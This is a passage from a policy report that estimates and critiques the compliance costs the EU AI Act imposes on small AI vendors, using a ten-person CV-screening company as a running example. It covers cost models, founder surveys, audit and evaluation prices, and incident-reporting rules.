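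The half-and-half split matters just as much, and the team gave no data to support it. If set-up and documentation costs didn't fall at all with company size, the company would pay €186,000–286,000. If they fell in proportion to staff numbers, it would pay €75,000–85,000. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for the product file, since the Act's nine headings are the same for everyone. Procedures, though, should be much cheaper to write for ten people who share a room than for 100.

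The formula also leaves out the annual €29,277 for the five requirements. Some of that may already be counted, since the new employee could do the work of the extra fifth of a post. Adding €16,500–29,300, depending on the overlap, brings the company's costs to roughly €147,000–215,000 in the first year and €79,000–92,000 in each later year. If it sells €1 million a year, those costs are 15–21% of its revenue in the first year and 8–9% afterwards.

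These amounts are smaller than the €250,000 a year that cut the textbook market for hiring tools from 19 firms to 13. If the set-up costs are spread over five years, the same market would support 15 or 16 firms. A niche market one twenty-fifth the size would still drop from three firms to two.

Renda and colleagues were less concerned about small firms than their own formula suggests they should have been. They accepted that the set-up cost might deter new entrants but cautioned against overstating the effect, citing an estimate that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, cost firms €330–495 per employee. For a ten-person firm, their formula gives a cost per employee at least 35 times as high.

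### The €31 billion dispute

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost is €31 billion over five years, from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also estimated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would face up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

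CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had misused the CEPS study. The Center had probably multiplied the 17% by the highest forecast of total AI investment in the EU, as if every AI system were high-risk and no firm already did any of the compliance work.

The study's own tables support this explanation. Before any deductions, and with the higher of its two market forecasts, its yearly figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. The same tables show how much each assumption matters:

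| What the total covers, EU, 2021–2025 | Cost |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no deduction | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, minus business as usual | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of systems, minus business as usual | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |
| 10% of systems, lower market forecast, without conformity assessment | €1.0 billion |

If the deduction for business as usual is applied first, it accounts for about a quarter of the gap between €31.3 billion and €2.4 billion, and the share of AI that counts as high-risk accounts for the rest. Mueller said the Act would designate more than a third of the economy, outside finance, as high-risk. CEPS answered that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, not the whole sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place. The Commission expected 5–15% of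 AI systems to be high-risk.

CEPS is right about how the law works, but the 10% was a guess, and the study states that the real share is unknown. Even if 35% of systems were high-risk, the study's method would give about €8.5 billion before conformity assessment, a little over a quarter of Mueller's total. None of the high-risk duties applied in those five years.

The €400,000 is easier to defend. The study itself gives €401,450 as the top of its range for the first-year costs of a 100-person firm without a quality system, so "up to €400,000" is a fair reading of it. CEPS suggested that the Center had simply added €330,000 and €71,400, and objected that only a firm with no quality system would pay all of that.

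Mueller's claim is misleading if applied to small firms in general. About €114,000 of the €401,450 pays for outside assessors, whom most providers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III don't need. A firm of ten people would also pay much less in total than a firm of 100, though far more per employee.

### A consultancy's three scenarios

Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues at the consultancy Intellera tried to improve on the CEPS study for small firms. They wrote their paper, *The AI Act*, in late 2022, before the EU had settled the law's text. Their model firm has 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and sells €23.2 million of AI products a year. It counts as an SME under EU law, but it has fifteen times as many staff as the ten-person company.

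The paper's first scenario applies the CEPS method directly. It divides the firm's revenue by €170,000, which gives about 136 AI units, and multiplies that number by €29,277. Adding €16,800 for a conformity assessment brings the total to about €4 million a year, or 17% of revenue. That equals the work of 71 full-time employees in a firm of 150, which the paper describes as hardly feasible.

Their second scenario replaces revenue with research and development spending, which they assumed to be 15% of revenue. They reasoned that much of a software firm's revenue pays for support and other services that have little to do with compliance. The substitution cuts their estimate to €611,000.

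In the third they abandoned the CEPS method and added up three items:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Software subscriptions for data governance, AI governance and quality management | €146,400 |
| Compliance work, at 4% of research and development spending | €138,000 |
| Conformity assessment | €16,800 |
| **Total** | **€301,200** |

They considered this the most realistic of the three, at 1.3% of revenue. It omits the one-off cost of setting up the systems. The 4% is the middle of a 2–6% range, which they based on evidence they said they had collected but did not describe. The total would be €232,000 at 2% and €370,000 at 6%.

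Pellegrino and colleagues also made a mistake in the subscriptions. They counted €71,400 as the yearly fee for a quality management platform, citing the CEPS study, but in that study the figure covers the annual audit plus the salary of the employee who runs the system. A software licence should cost far less, and it would not replace the employee.

The final version of the third scenario adds help from European Digital Innovation Hubs, publicly funded centres that advise small firms on technology. If the hubs did all of the record-keeping and half of the work on user information, and took on a similar share of the other costs, the firm's bill would fall to €229,444. This assumes that the hubs work without profit and have enough staff. Most of the €72,000 would shift from the firm to taxpayers, and the hubs would reduce the total cost only by reusing work across firms.

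Applying the third scenario to the ten-person company shows that these numbers transfer poorly between firms of different sizes. With sales of €1 million, the company would spend €150,000 on research and development, and 4% of that is only €6,000. The subscriptions and the assessment would bring the total to about €169,000, or 17% of revenue. This is within the CEPS formula's range of €130,000–185,000. The agreement means little, however, because the subscription prices are for a firm of 150 people and almost half of their total is Cobbaert's €71,400, relabeled.

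### What the Digital Omnibus is supposed to save

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the amendments to the AI Act the Commission proposed in November 2025 would save €297–433 million a year.

| Change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to train staff in AI | 1.65 million firms × 13.5% that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
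| Delay high-risk duties until standards exist | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 25% × €8,000 × 1,250 firms | €2.5 million |
| No registration for exempt systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |

More than half of the savings come from dropping a duty to make sure that staff understand AI, which applied to every firm that uses AI, whatever the risk. The officials guessed that this duty costs each firm €1,000. In their survey of 44 companies that had volunteered to comply early, 36% of those who answered expected to spend up to €10,000 a year. The officials used a lower figure because large firms were over-represented and many firms would train their staff anyway. The ten-person company would save €1,000 at most.

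The savings from the delay matter more to providers of high-risk systems. The officials asked the same companies how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The officials reported an average increase of 34%.

Using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the other two, and zero for firms that gave no figure reproduces that number exactly. Averaging only the firms that gave a figure yields about 57%, which would raise the savings to €113–340 million. Either average reflects the expectations of a small sample of companies that had not yet had to comply.

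The officials' estimate of 1,250 small mid-caps with high-risk AI systems seems too high. They started from 38,000 small mid-caps in the EU and said that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that about 10% of the developers would have high-risk systems. Multiplying these together gives about 520 firms. The higher figure seems to leave out the 41%, so the savings should be about €1 million. The document calls its 25% cut in paperwork costs "conservative" but gives no source for it. The figure matches the European Commission's (2025) general target for reducing administrative burdens by the end of 2029.

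The €8,000 in the same row is the rounded sum of two amounts from the CEPS study, €4,390 for record-keeping and €3,627 for user information. In 2025 the Commission was still relying on estimates of hours that the CEPS team made before the Act had a text.

Press reports made the relief for small firms look much larger. Eunews (2025) reported that simpler technical documentation for SMEs and small mid-caps would save at least €225 million a year. That is almost the same as the €222.75 million for staff training plus the €2.5 million for small mid-caps, so about 99% of the figure comes from staff training rather than documentation.

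The table gives no value for one change that would help the ten-person company. The original Act offered a simplified quality management system only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, so the company did not qualify. The proposal extended this option to all SMEs. The officials estimated that it would reach about 7,000 more firms but did not estimate the saving per firm. On the CEPS formula, setting up the quality system costs the company €44,000–88,000, so a simplification that halved this would save it €22,000–44,000.

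These estimates are for the proposal, which differs in places from the law the EU adopted in 2026. For example, the law kept the registration duty for exempt systems, so the estimated saving from removing it will not occur. The law also sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties to start, while the proposal would have started them once standards were available, with a final deadline.

The Jacques Delors Centre, in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), called the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warned that other effects could outweigh the savings. The criticism is fair for the AI Act. The officials acknowledged that a delay would also postpone the law's protection of fundamental rights, but their calculation leaves out the resulting harm, for example to job applicants whom a biased tool rejects in the meantime.

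### What the models leave out

The CEPS study leaves out the cost of the risk management system that the Act requires, because the 2020 policy paper didn't list one. Pellegrino and colleagues concluded that the study therefore probably underestimates the true cost, but they also left risk management out of their own scenarios to keep their results comparable with the study's. The five requirements also don't cover monitoring the product after sale or reporting serious incidents, although the full-time employee could do some of that work.

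Renda and colleagues also excluded legal fees, because these depend on a firm's size, its preferences and the final text of the law. Lawyers and consultants quoted rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour, so 50 hours of advice would cost the ten-person company €12,500–80,000. Firms expected to need the most help with training data, record-keeping and user information. Everyone the team consulted agreed that legal fees would hit small firms hardest, because few of them employ a lawyer. Excluding the fees therefore makes the burden on small and large firms look more equal than it is.

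The study partly covers the cost of changing standards by including €62,400 for an employee who is supposed to keep the company's procedures up to date. But it describes an industry that has already adjusted to the rules, and most of the harmonised standards don't exist yet. If the surveyed companies are right that working without standards adds 34% to costs, the company's first year would cost €197,000–288,000 instead of €147,000–215,000. The study also leaves out the cost of repeating tests when a supplier withdraws the model that a product depends on.

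The largest cost the study leaves out may be delay. It calls late market entry "a major opportunity cost" but doesn't estimate it. At the study's wage of €32 an hour, a company with ten employees spends €52,000 a month on wages. The company can't sell its tool until the file is complete, so if the paperwork delays the launch by three months, it will pay €156,000 in wages before its first sale. That is as much as the compliance work might cost. A large HR software firm would lose sales of the delayed product but could pay salaries from sales of its other products.

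## What small vendors report in surveys, interviews and case studies

Cost models multiply assumed hours by assumed wages, and one way to check them is to ask small firms what they have spent. This is hard to do for the AI Act because its duties for hiring tools don't begin until December 2027. A founder who gives a figure today is either describing the cost of some other rule or making a forecast.

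### PerceptIn's permits

PerceptIn was a California start-up that ran small driverless vehicles in the United States, Europe, Japan and China. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, described three of its projects that went over budget. Wu was the firm's chief operating officer and Liu its chief executive.

A European city invited PerceptIn to run a pilot and asked how it would reduce the risks in 40 different situations. The firm had budgeted 20 person-days, or $10,000, to respond. The work took 400 person-days and cost $200,000, because each answer from the engineers led to more questions. For a company of ten, 400 person-days is two months of everyone's work.

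China had no rules that PerceptIn could budget for, so the company wrote its own test plan and spent $25,000 a month on a site where it could simulate traffic and show officials that the vehicles were safe. In Japan it spent $500,000 over two years on publicity and preparation to win the government's confidence. Across all its projects, compliance cost an average of $344,000 per deployment, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. Wu and Liu don't show how they calculated the compliance average, but the three compliance bills they describe average about $333,000.

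None of this money was spent on complying with the AI Act. PerceptIn's European project began in late 2018, more than two years before the Commission proposed the law, and the firm needed permission to put vehicles on the road. *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (Wu and Liu, 2021) describes an application that took over seven months and produced a restricted permit lasting one month. Wu and Liu's later article contrasts the firm's costs with the CEPS estimate of about 17% of development cost, but the firm's costs were for road permits and publicity, while the CEPS estimate was for software paperwork.

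The ten-person company can assess its own CV-screening tool, so it needs no permit. It might still face open-ended questioning, as PerceptIn did. Without a standard, nobody could tell PerceptIn when an answer was good enough.

Rules also helped PerceptIn at times. It urged officials in Shenzhen to regulate test drives, and six months later it could apply for a permit there. In Japan, the transport ministry's approval at one site meant the company did not have to repeat the initial certification at the next. But in the United States, its safety data from California did not count in Indiana.

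### An invented income statement

The most misleading number from Wu and Liu's 2023 article describes a hypothetical firm. They invented a start-up and a "tech giant", then tripled each one's fixed compliance cost.

| | Start-up, before | Start-up, after | "Tech giant", before | "Tech giant", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Gross profit (40%) | $800,000 | $800,000 | $8,000,000 | $8,000,000 |
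| Fixed compliance cost | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Variable compliance cost (5%) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Other expenses | $240,000 | $240,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Operating income | $260,000 | −$140,000 | $4,400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Operating margin | 13% | −7% | 22% | 20% |

The extra $400,000 is 20% of the start-up's revenue, so its margin has to fall by 20 points. An extra $400,000 in rent would reduce it by the same amount. The table is not evidence that any rule has tripled anyone's costs. The "tech giant" has lower sales than the 150-person firm that Pellegrino and colleagues counted as an SME.

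Wu and Liu described the fall from 13% to −7% as a simulation, both in their paper and in *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, a version they wrote for Kennedy School Review, a student journal at Harvard. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary in favour of a federal law to override state AI rules, omits that label and presents the fall as a finding by "Harvard Kennedy School researchers". It also states that PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 for American regulation and paid more than $344,000. The $10,000 was the budget for the European city, and the $344,000 was the average across the firm's projects worldwide.

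### What firms expect the AI Act to cost

Interviews about the AI Act itself have produced smaller and vaguer figures. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations for the German AI Association, a trade body. The organisations had between five and 4,000 staff and included the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Kilian sits on the association's board and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems.

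Some interviewees expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company thought certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology firms estimated €200,000–300,000 a year. Kilian and colleagues summarise these estimates as €100,000–300,000 a year, but that range combines a few answers from different industries about different costs. For comparison, the CEPS formula puts the ten-person company's costs at €79,000–92,000 a year after the first year.

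The interviewees' time estimate deserves more weight because it draws on experience. They said meeting a single technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, typically takes 12 months even with outside help. Kilian and colleagues expected about 35 standards under the Act. A firm can work on several at once, but a company with ten employees can't work on many.

A year later, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who directs the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, wrote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a 50-person company with a high-risk product would pay €320,000–600,000 in initial costs. Her footnote for the €600,000 lists €300,000 for annual operations, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, all from the German study. She added up costs that different firms expected, some of them annual, and treated the total as one firm's initial costs.

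Start-ups had given similar forecasts before the law was final. European AI associations questioned founders and investors for Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). The AI news site ActuIA reported that half of the start-ups put the cost of compliance at €160,000–330,000, and half did not know whether they could afford it. The top of that range matches the CEPS study's highest one-off figure for a firm of 100 people, so respondents may have picked from ranges that the organisers took from that study instead of estimating their own costs.

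### Reported delays and calculated losses

*EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports a poll of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States, conducted by TechnoMetrica for The App Association, a trade group. In the EU and Britain, 58% of developers said regulation had delayed a launch, compared with 44% in the United States, which has no comparable federal AI law. The 14-point gap is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 58%, since many developers evidently blame regulation wherever they are. The gap still reflects every kind of rule, including data protection and competition law.

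The survey also asked firms whether they got access to AI tools as early as firms in other regions. In Europe, 46% reported minor delays and 14% significant ones. This question doesn't measure the cost of assurance. If an American company releases a feature late in Europe, small European developers may lose business, but the delay doesn't create compliance work for them.

The App Association reported that delays cost the average firm in the EU and Britain $109,000–375,000 a year (€94,000–322,000). No firm gave that figure. The association calculated it from two parts:

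- Lost revenue: $2.15 million median revenue × 29% of firms losing clients × an assumed 5–10% loss = $31,000–62,000.
- Lost savings: $1.75 million in operating expenses × a delay of 3–12 months × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = $78,000–313,000.

The last four factors are the share of firms that save money with AI, the share facing delays, the share of savings that depends on the delayed tools, and the share that workarounds can't recover. The last two of these are assumptions. The formula leaves out how much AI saves a firm, so it treats the entire operating budget as a potential saving. The European firms that saved money reported a median saving of 8.9%. Including that figure would cut the lost savings to $7,000–28,000 and the total to about $38,000–90,000.

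Even so, TechRound's *Experts Comment* reported the original range as something the survey "found", and attributed the losses to legal uncertainty.

DutchBasecamp, which supports start-ups, partnered with the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, to survey tech founders. According to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 79% had experienced regulatory friction in the past year, and nearly a quarter had spent more than 30% of their budget on compliance. ITPro doesn't give the number of founders or the response rate, and the questions covered all EU and national rules.

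Sorting the figures by whether anyone has paid them gives this picture:

| Who | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptIn | $200,000 | Permit for one European pilot | Paid |
| PerceptIn | $300,000 a year | Test site in China | Paid |
| PerceptIn | $500,000 over two years | Publicity and preparation in Japan | Paid |
| Nearly a quarter of DutchBasecamp's founders | Over 30% of budget | All EU and national rules | Paid, by their own account |
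| Half the start-ups in the 2022 survey | €160,000–330,000 | Draft AI Act | Expected |
| Firms that Kilian and colleagues interviewed | About €100,000 a year, plus managers' time | AI Act compliance staff | Expected |
| One medical technology company in the same study | Over €200,000 | Certification | Expected |
| Legal technology firms in the same study | €200,000–300,000 a year | Compliance | Unclear, as the duties had not begun |
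| Average firm in the EU and Britain, by The App Association's formula | €94,000–322,000 a year | Delayed tools and launches | Calculated |

Firms have started spending on the AI Act too, but mostly in staff time that nobody has priced.

### The cost of not knowing

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) give the fullest account of that early work in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. For the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, they held 15 interviews and a 15-person workshop in September and October 2025 with companies of all sizes and civil society groups.

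Doreen Soeder, who runs compliance at the medical software firm Tiplu, had worked on the Act for about a year and a half with a developer interested in regulation. She still didn't know how anyone would audit the firm or which tasks it could postpone. Other companies were deliberately waiting because no authority was enforcing the rules yet.

Some of the uncertainty is about which systems count as high-risk. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, assessed 628 German AI start-ups from their public descriptions, using a language model with legal experts checking the results. It could not classify 69 of them (11%) because the classification depended on technical details or on how customers would use the product. A vendor in that position doesn't know whether compliance will cost six figures or almost nothing.

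The ten-person company's tool scores job applicants, so it is clearly high-risk, but the company is unsure what evidence will be enough. A manufacturer told Kilian and colleagues that it could document its development process but didn't know which validation methods would be acceptable. Published standards would settle that question for firms of every size, whereas an exemption would only remove the duty for small firms.

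Founders often rank uncertainty above expense. According to ITPro, much of the cost in DutchBasecamp's survey came from not knowing what compliance would require. AIDAQ's *Startups are fully committed to artificial intelligence* reports a survey that asked German start-ups what held them back from using AI. Data protection requirements came up in 33% of answers, legal uncertainty in 27% and lack of money in 21%.

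### What buyers ask for

Some firms expect assurance to help them sell. Legal technology companies told Kilian and colleagues that meeting the high-risk standards could make them leaders in ethical AI and strengthen clients' trust. Established healthcare firms also saw a possible benefit, while younger companies mostly worried about barriers to innovation. In the 2022 survey, nearly 16% of start-ups expected the Act to help their business.

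One small legal technology firm told Hacker and colleagues that its customers were already asking whether it was preparing for the Act. Soeder had seen tenders that required a product to meet all legal requirements that might apply, now or in the future. No vendor can prove that its product will do this, and a small vendor may find it hard to refuse such a term.

Hacker and colleagues concluded that clients increasingly prefer large vendors because they assume large vendors comply, as theory predicts when buyers can't see quality. But the forklift maker Jungheinrich, speaking as a customer, said it still saw major deficits among small and mid-sized vendors, while Adobe and Microsoft offered a solid basis. If small vendors' documents are worse, the preference is partly justified, and better evidence could win back some of these customers.

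Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the German HR technology firm Empion, was the interviewee whose business is closest to the ten-person company's. She said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that Empion had always treated documentation as part of good engineering. Some customers hesitated over the Act, but Empion was prepared enough to reassure them, and deals still closed. Yet she also called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies and said that firms taking the law seriously were losing out to those that ignored it.

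Nobody in these interviews put a figure on sales won through assurance, and there is evidence that buyers don't always reward careful work. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI start-ups. Many valued scientific rigour but found that clients, investors and other outsiders either couldn't judge it or cared more about business priorities, so they marketed their products with hype they didn't believe. The entrepreneurs generally welcomed privacy regulation but had more mixed views of the US Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medical devices.

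### Who answers, and who is missing

Trade bodies helped to find many of the people in these studies. The German AI Association gave Hacker and colleagues access to its networks, and Kilian co-wrote both their study and the association's own, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Winecoff and Watkins recruited more widely, through mailing lists, social media, direct messages and their own contacts, but they didn't ask participants for their compliance costs.

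Respondents also had reasons to give high figures. Hacker and colleagues finished their interviews a few weeks before the Commission proposed amending the Act, when companies could hope complaints would bring relief. Kilian's testing company might benefit from firms' fear of the rules, although he and his co-authors recommended postponing them.

Later data allow a rough check on some of the forecasts. In 2022, start-ups' answers implied that 33–50% of AI systems would be high-risk, according to KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association. The appliedAI Institute for Europe later found that 25.4% of the German start-ups it could classify were high-risk, even though it counted each firm by its riskiest product. The criteria changed in between, so exaggeration explains at most part of the gap. The institute's figure is still well above the 5–15% of AI systems that the Commission expected, but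 counting firms this way will normally give a higher share than counting systems.

Investors' predictions have not come true so far. In the 2022 survey, 73% of venture capital firms expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive, and the association reported that investment in high-risk start-ups would fall. The appliedAI study found no difference in private funding between high-risk start-ups and the rest, though the duties had not begun and investors may not have known which firms were affected. Of the founders in DutchBasecamp's survey, 24% had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it, but the Commission's researchers found that 3.3–4.3% of start-ups with venture capital had moved.

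Missing firms create the opposite bias. Surveys and interviews leave out founders who read the Act and started a different business, or who closed before the research began. Some companies told Hacker and colleagues that they avoided high-risk products altogether, so any later count of compliance costs would exclude them. A survey of the remaining vendors would make the duties look more affordable than they are.

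PerceptIn is unusual because its executives published the company's costs before it closed. A Fortune commentary dates the closure to late 2025 and implies that regulation was to blame. But PerceptIn had operated for about nine years, and the commentary includes no financial accounts that would separate the cost of permits from other possible causes, such as too few customers for slow driverless vehicles.

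## The price of evaluations, audits and incident reports

Founders can only forecast what the AI Act will cost them, but researchers publish what they pay to run tests, and companies that sell compliance services publish estimates of audit fees. For a ten-person company, the size of each cost matters less than whether it rises with sales, as model fees do, or is paid once per product or once per firm.

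### Running a test

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that anyone can run on a model. The main expense is usually the fee that the model's supplier charges for processing the text. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated those fees at April 2025 prices:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
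| Cybench (hacking tasks) | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
| GAIA Level 3 (multi-step assistant tasks) | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

The GAIA test cost 135 times as much on GPT-4.5 as on DeepSeek-R1, so a vendor's choice of supplier also sets its testing bill.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, cost more to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 in fees to run one agent on eight standard benchmarks. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a set of software tasks cost more than $2,200 on the most expensive of three models, and developers may need dozens of passes.

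Model prices are falling, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, had stayed roughly constant, and that a few models had become very expensive to test on it.

The CV screener avoids most of this because it reads each document once. Assuming model fees of one cent per CV, a test on 10,000 CVs costs $100.

Some vendors also check their product continuously by having a second model grade the first one's output. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that this can easily take 10–15% of an organisation's spending on models in production. Because the cost grows with use, it takes no larger a share of a small vendor's spending than of a large one's.

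### Building the right test

General benchmarks don't measure whether a hiring tool shortlists women or older applicants less often than equally qualified men or younger applicants, so the company has to build that test itself.

The cheapest way to test a hiring tool for bias is to take 1,000 CVs, copy them with names that suggest a different sex or ethnic origin, and compare the scores. At a cent each, the 2,000 scores cost $20, and nobody has to disclose their ethnic origin. But this test detects only discrimination by name, and a tool can also give people lower scores for career gaps, foreign degrees or the school they attended.

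To catch that, the company needs real applicants whose ethnic origin it knows, and a lot of them. Let p be the share of most applicants that the tool shortlists, q the lower share it shortlists from a minority group, and r the number of other applicants for each member of the group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of CVs the company needs from the group is about:

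7.85 × [q(1 − q) + p(1 − p)/r] / (p − q)²

If p is 20%, q is 16% and the group makes up 5% of applicants, then r is 19 and the answer is about 700 CVs from the group. A random sample would need about 14,000 CVs to include that many.

Scoring 14,000 CVs costs $140, but collecting them lawfully, with ethnic origin recorded, costs far more. Sharing a test set among several vendors would spread the expense.

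Outside experts are the other large cost. A bias audit checks a tool for discrimination, and red-teaming means hiring people to make it misbehave. Both are mostly skilled labor. Ten days of work would cost €20,000 at €250 an hour, the lowest rate that lawyers and consultants quoted to the CEPS team. That is 2% of the ten-person company's sales, and the company would pay again after a major change to the product. The figure is only an illustration, since testers may charge more or less than lawyers do.

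### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An outside certifier reviews the firm's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate covers the firm's management of AI, not the fairness of a particular tool. The AI Act doesn't require it, but a vendor may want it to reassure buyers.

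Most published prices come from companies that sell compliance software or advice. These sources include Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification*, CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* and two pages by the consultancy Elevate Consult, including *Is Managed ISO 42001 Compliance Support Worth Your Budget*.

| Seller | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Vanta | Certifier's first audit | $7,000–20,000 |
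| CertPro | Certifier's first audit, attributed to the certifier BSI | $5,000–25,000 |
| Elevate Consult | First-year audits by the certifier Schellman | $20,000–40,000 |
| Elevate Consult | First certification by BSI or DNV | $25,000–50,000 |
| CertPro | Whole project, small to mid-sized firm | $15,000–60,000 |
| Elevate Consult | Whole project, 50–200 staff | $85,000–150,000 |

The sellers disagree widely on price, and their two ranges for BSI overlap only at $25,000. Whatever the right figure, small firms face a minimum cost, because the document review alone takes at least two days even for a very small company. Elevate Consult estimates that annual follow-up audits cost most organisations another $8,000–15,000 each.

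The same consultancy's prices provide a rough check on the CEPS study's guess that half of most compliance costs for a 100-person firm don't vary with its size. A whole project starts at $85,000 for firms with 50–200 staff, $180,000 for 200–500 staff and $350,000 for larger firms. If the lowest price in each band applies to the smallest firm in it, the cost roughly doubles between 50 and 200 staff and quadruples between 50 and 500, almost exactly as the guess implies. Applied to these prices, the guess also implies that a firm of ten would pay about $64,000, or $6,400 per employee, compared with $700 at a firm of 500. The prices are marketing figures, so they are only weak support for the guess.

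Firms pay for staff time on top of the invoices. Elevate Consult expects a mid-sized firm to spend three to six person-months on certification, worth $30,000–80,000, although the heading above that estimate gives $80,000–150,000. The same amount of work would take 2.5–5% of the ten-person company's annual staff time, compared with 0.1–0.2% at a firm of 250.

Audit fees may not fall soon. ISMS.online, another seller, says demand for accredited auditors often exceeds supply, and it expects prices to drop as more auditors qualify.

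| Part of assurance | Price | Grows with | Getting cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of a standard benchmark | From under $1 to over $2,200 | Models and versions tested | Yes for a given model quality, but newer tests are longer |
| Continuous grading by a second model | 10–15% of model fees | Use | Yes, with model prices |
| Bias test for hiring | $20–140 to run, at a cent per CV, plus data and staff | Products | Running it, yes; the data, no |
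| Outside bias audit or red-teaming | €20,000 for ten days (illustration) | Products and major changes | Little, while it depends on expert hours |
| ISO/IEC 42001 project | $15,000–150,000 | Firms, and partly staff numbers | Not while auditors are scarce |
| Staff time for certification | Three to six person-months | Firms | Drafting, yes; judgement, less so |

### Whether software can close the gap

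Open-source test collections and AI-drafted documents have already made some of this work cheaper. Some researchers expect software to do nearly all of it. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that manual methods can't keep up with AI systems that change constantly. They propose a program in which an "Inspector" checks the system against the law and reports any breach, and a "Mechanic" repairs the fault and runs the Inspector again. They expect this to lower compliance costs and help new firms enter markets.

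Software that lowers compliance costs could help small vendors considerably. If it cut every vendor's fixed compliance cost from €150,000 to €30,000 a year, a company with sales of €1 million would spend 3% of its revenue on compliance instead of 15%, and a rival with sales of €100 million would spend 0.03% instead of 0.15%. The small company would still spend 100 times the share its rival does, but the gap would shrink from almost 15 percentage points to about three.

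That depends on the software being reliable. Marino and Lane offer a design and a way to test it, but no evidence that it works. They note that researchers had not yet specified how to measure the performance of such programs. They worry most about false passes, where the Inspector approves a system that breaks the law, because nobody then fixes the fault. A false pass can happen when the program lacks a relevant fact, works from old information, or receives wrong information from a supplier. They describe checking suppliers' information remotely as an open problem, and the ten-person company would depend on that information.

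Even if compliance-checking software judged each of the thirteen parts of a quality management system correctly 95% of the time, it would get all thirteen right only 51% of the time, assuming its errors were independent. A large vendor has compliance staff who can review the result, but a firm of ten would be buying the software to avoid hiring such staff.

Under the CEPS formula, documenting the product and the quality system accounts for only 6–10% of the ten-person company's first-year cost, though software could also help write the procedures. A program can draft a convincing section on bias from the company's notes, but it can't supply the missing data if nobody has measured how the tool treats older applicants. It can draft an equally convincing section for a careless vendor, so buyers and authorities will need to see the underlying test results. Automated compliance will probably reduce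 small vendors' disadvantage, but it won't remove it while data and independent testing stay expensive.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these outcomes, a CV screener is most likely to cause a breach of fundamental rights.

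The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reads that part narrowly, and would require a report only for breaches that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A single qualified applicant misjudged by the tool would probably not count, but a pattern would. The draft doesn't specify how many people make a breach large-scale, so a vendor whose customers each have a few hundred applicants may find it hard to know when to report.

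Under the draft, harm can be reportable even if the tool doesn't make the final decision. If software rejects qualified people because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer considers only those who pass, the draft treats the harm as indirect but still reportable. The incident must also result from intended use or foreseeable misuse, not from a user's unexpected error.

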